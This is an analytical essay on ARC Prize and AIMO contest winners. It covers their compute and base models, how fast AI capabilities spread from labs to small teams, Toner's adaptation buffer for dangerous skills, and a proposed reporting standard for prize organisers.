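| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 winner | Tufa Labs | Five named in July | – |

The two NVIDIA teams were small only in headcount. Both used the company's own software for training models and generating data, and Ivan Sorokin was on both teams. Some members compete on Kaggle as part of their jobs. Christof Henkel, one of the AIMO2 winners, ranked first among the site's 23 million users after that contest.

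The 2026 results are better evidence of what small teams can do. Faisal reports that Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track, came second on ARC-AGI-3 and took about $450,000 in prizes. Tufa Labs is a small company in Zurich, and Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) names five people on the company's team, including the founder. But more people may have joined Tufa's team before November, and Chen may have had an organisation behind him, since the name Fields Model also appears in the title of a Japanese event for AIMO winners.

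A team's headcount also doesn't show how much computing it used. The cloud company Lambda lent the ARChitects one to three GH200 machines throughout the 2025 contest, sixteen H100 GPUs for its last two weeks, and eight A100 GPUs for about three weeks (ARChitects, 2025). If all of these ran constantly, and each GH200 machine counts as one GPU, the total is between 15,000 and 25,000 GPU-hours. The main training run for the final model took 39 hours on eight H100s, or 312 GPU-hours, which is 1% to 2% of that total.

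At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the training run would have cost about $780 and the whole programme $37,000 to $63,000. The team's second prize was $10,000. Training the model is cheap enough for an individual once a team knows what works, but finding that out takes far more computing. The ARChitects, for instance, spent weeks early in the contest generating puzzles they never used.

Winners are also unrepresentative because they are the best of a very large field. Trelis describes a more ordinary result in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*. Two people spent most of three months training models to write puzzle-solving programs, and scored 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2, or two tasks out of 120. That is a single case, but even the fifth-placed team in 2025 scored only 6.53%, so NVARC's 24% was far above what was typical for a small team.

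The clearest evidence of what one person can build from scratch comes from outside the prize lists. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model in an hour and a half on a single gaming GPU, an RTX 5090. The model learned only from the puzzles, with no pretrained base. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The 7% is close to the fourth-placed score in 2025, although public tasks are a less reliable test than private ones.

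### What the winners built on

Most entrants download a base model that would have cost far more to train than they could spend. NVARC and NemoSkills both started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Tufa's June entry also used a Qwen model, while the second- and third-place teams put Google's Gemma model into a template the organisers had written, according to ARC Prize.

Larger models also produced much of the training data. According to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, the NVIDIA team collected about 620,000 discussions from the Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics, and used a Qwen model to extract the problems. DeepSeek-R1 then generated 4.2 million solutions and QwQ-32B another million, each up to 16,384 tokens long. The team kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer.

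Those 5.2 million solutions would total 85 billion tokens if each were the maximum length. A contest computer with four L4 GPUs generated about 490 tokens per second for Nguyen and Trinh. At that rate, it would need five and a half years to generate them all, even if DeepSeek-R1 fitted on it. The true total was lower because many solutions were shorter, but much larger machines still did most of the computation behind the entry.

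The data also took skill to make. NVIDIA's team wanted solutions that mix reasoning with Python, but neither DeepSeek-R1 nor QwQ-32B produced them when prompted. The team generated 1.2 million with a different model and kept only 15,000, because in most of the others the code added nothing. The team then trained QwQ-32B on those, used it to generate more, filtered the results and repeated the process with its own model, eventually producing 1.7 million usable solutions.

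Ordinary programs can also produce practice material, without a large model. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a contest entry whose makers used such programs to generate more than 2.3 million puzzles, using symmetries, transformations and cellular automata (simple rules that update a grid step by step). They trained a model of about 200 million parameters on these puzzles.

Entrants build on the previous year's winning code. NVARC improved on the ARChitects' 2024 system and the Tiny Recursive Model, and Case and Danger then added their program to NVARC's solution. They scored 31.53%, only about four points more than NVARC, so their result shows what two people can add to a published system, not what they could build without one.

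ARC Prize makes teams release their code, pays them to improve on each other's work and gives newcomers a working template. This speeds up the spread of capability that the contest might be used to measure. Few other capabilities get similar support, so they may take longer to spread.

### What small teams can do outside a contest

The contest rules can hide how much a small team can do. Poetiq, for example, is a small company with no large model of its own. Its system has a lab's model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and sends errors back for correction, then combines several independent attempts. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for Poetiq at about $31 per task. Google's strongest mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think,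 had scored 45% at $77.16 per task.

A small team therefore beat the lab that made the model, at less than half the cost per task. Poetiq could not have done this in 2025 if it had been limited to contest hardware and open weights. The result is still narrow. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq acknowledged that its puzzle solver is specialised, but said the larger system behind it is meant for general use.

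People who enter the contest can also do work that falls outside its rules. Jean-François Puget, one of NVARC's two members, co-wrote an August 2026 post by NVIDIA (2026) about a harness called AVO. With AVO, Claude Opus 5 went from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal calls GPT-6.2 Astra's later 100% the first by any model, so NVIDIA's result probably comes from the public games. NVIDIA is a large company, but a much smaller team could also write a harness and pay to use Opus 5.

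Ordinary customers get a capability when a lab starts selling it. The date it becomes downloadable matters more to people the lab would refuse to serve, and to anyone who needs to work offline or keep data private. Prize entries are more relevant to these users than to the average small business.

### Why large developers can stay ahead while access widens

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their lead. Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations of computing, and training with that much computing gives a model with performance

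p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so a given level of performance costs less. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Large developers benefit from this too, so they can keep reaching new capabilities first.

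The size of the delay follows from a simple extension of the model. Suppose the cost of reaching any given level falls by a factor g each year, and a lab always spends R times as much on training as a small team. The small team reaches the lab's level after

ln R / ln g

years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Pilz and colleagues put the improvement in chips at a doubling every two years, or 1.4 times a year, so together g is about 8.5. A team with a hundredth of the lab's budget would then be 2.2 years behind, and a team with a ten-thousandth would be 4.3 years behind.

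Contest teams were at most a few months behind because they did not have to train a base model. As Pilz and colleagues point out, a developer that releases its parameters lets everyone else skip that investment. The short lags on Kaggle therefore depend on companies such as Alibaba, Google and OpenAI continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, the delay for new capabilities could grow from months to years, although everyone would keep the models already released.

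Pilz and colleagues also argue that when the leaders are close to the highest useful performance, they gain little from further efficiency and smaller developers catch up. The leaders reached this point on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, so the small gap there between Chen's entry and the best lab model is weak evidence about the gap on harder problems, where there is still room to improve.

The price of running models is falling generally as well, but the cost of contest entries has fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, it would take two to three years for the cost of scoring 54% on ARC-AGI-2 to fall from Poetiq's $31 to 20 cents. Eleven months after Poetiq's result, Chen far exceeded that score for about 20 cents. Some of the difference is because Poetiq's method was an expensive way to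 reach 54%, and much of the rest is probably due to specialisation. Forecasters should not expect the price of an ordinary task to fall this quickly.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability matters most when the capability is dangerous. Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During the buffer, society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare, for example by improving power grid security or stockpiling protective equipment.

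Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Governments can track the few developers that train the largest models. But the skill a novice would need to attack a power grid stays the same while the cost of an AI with that skill keeps falling. Preventing access forever would require increasingly intrusive controls on more and more ordinary computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation was very costly, and was enforceable to some degree only because weapons need enriched uranium.

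According to Toner, governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide access or by forecasting the capability earlier. The buffer can begin before any model has the capability, and Toner thought it had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because developers' tests showed models getting close. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling who has a capability becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, so governments should also work on reducing the harm from a capability, however widely it has spread.

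The best general estimate for small users comes from Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis of models that fit on one gaming GPU costing under $2,500. These models matched the best lab models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

The sixteen-month figure for gpt-oss-120b in May 2026 is not directly comparable with this estimate because it includes the ten months after the model's release, during which the model did not change. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it was about six months behind o3-mini. Newer small models may have shortened the delay since then. gpt-oss-120b also needs a much larger GPU than the ones Epoch AI considered.

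### What a policymaker can take from a prize date

A prize result shows that a system was freely available by a certain date, though it may have been available earlier. By 4 December 2026, when ARC Prize announced the results, anyone could download a system that scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. That disproves any forecast that no such system would exist until 2027.

The result does not show how long the buffer is, even for the same puzzles. A lab's public score, like a prize entry, gives only the latest date by which a level was reached, so subtracting one date from the other can overstate or understate the buffer. For Chen's score, GPT-5.6's release in July and the announcement in December are 148 days apart. If OpenAI had reached that level three months before release, the buffer would be about eight months. If some other downloadable system had reached it in September, the buffer would be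 shorter than 148 days.

Dangerous skills are harder still to judge, since none of these prizes tests them. Contest puzzles come with thousands of public examples and automatic marking, and thousands of teams compete to solve them. A skill without these advantages could take much longer to spread. It could also spread sooner than a contest would suggest, because attackers don't have to follow a compute cap. The buffer had already ended for one dangerous skill by October 2026, when Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

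Prize entries do support one worry about buffers, Toner's concern that new techniques could suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. Contest teams have repeatedly achieved similar gains on puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh, for example, gained 17 points with Qwen3.8-27B, mostly by changing how they ran it. A government that tests an open-weight model only on its release day may therefore underestimate what other people will be able to do with it a few months later, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

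### A reporting standard for organisers

Organisers could make prize results much more useful by asking each winner to report:

- the number of people on the team, their employers and any sponsors
- the GPU-hours and type of GPU used in preparation, with the final training run listed separately from the experiments
- the base model, the date its weights came out, and any larger models that produced training data
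- the earlier code the team used, and what that code scores without the team's changes
- the date the system first reached its winning score, and its average over several runs.

Most of this would cost teams little, because they already have the information. The ARChitects published much of it voluntarily.

Organisers would also need to test past winners and lab models on the same hidden problems each year. They could write several sets in advance, use one each year to test that year's lab models, the best open-weight models and every past winner, and then retire it. Organisers can rerun past winners on every set because prize entries run offline from saved files, whereas labs withdraw their old models. If NVARC scored 24% on one set and 28% on the next, the second set was probably easier, and the organisers could adjust the lab scores.

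Past winners would be cheap to rerun, and even a lab system as expensive as Poetiq's would cost only a few thousand dollars to run. A score near 50% on 120 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the organisers should treat small differences as ties and report a range of dates for the lag.

ARC Prize could start with the 120 private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which it no longer needs to keep for ranking entries. Faisal reports that the 2026 results ended the ARC-AGI-2 contest and that the organisers plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. ARC Prize could give the private tasks once to every lab model from 2025 and 2026 that is still available, and compare the results with the scores of NVARC and Chen on the same tasks.
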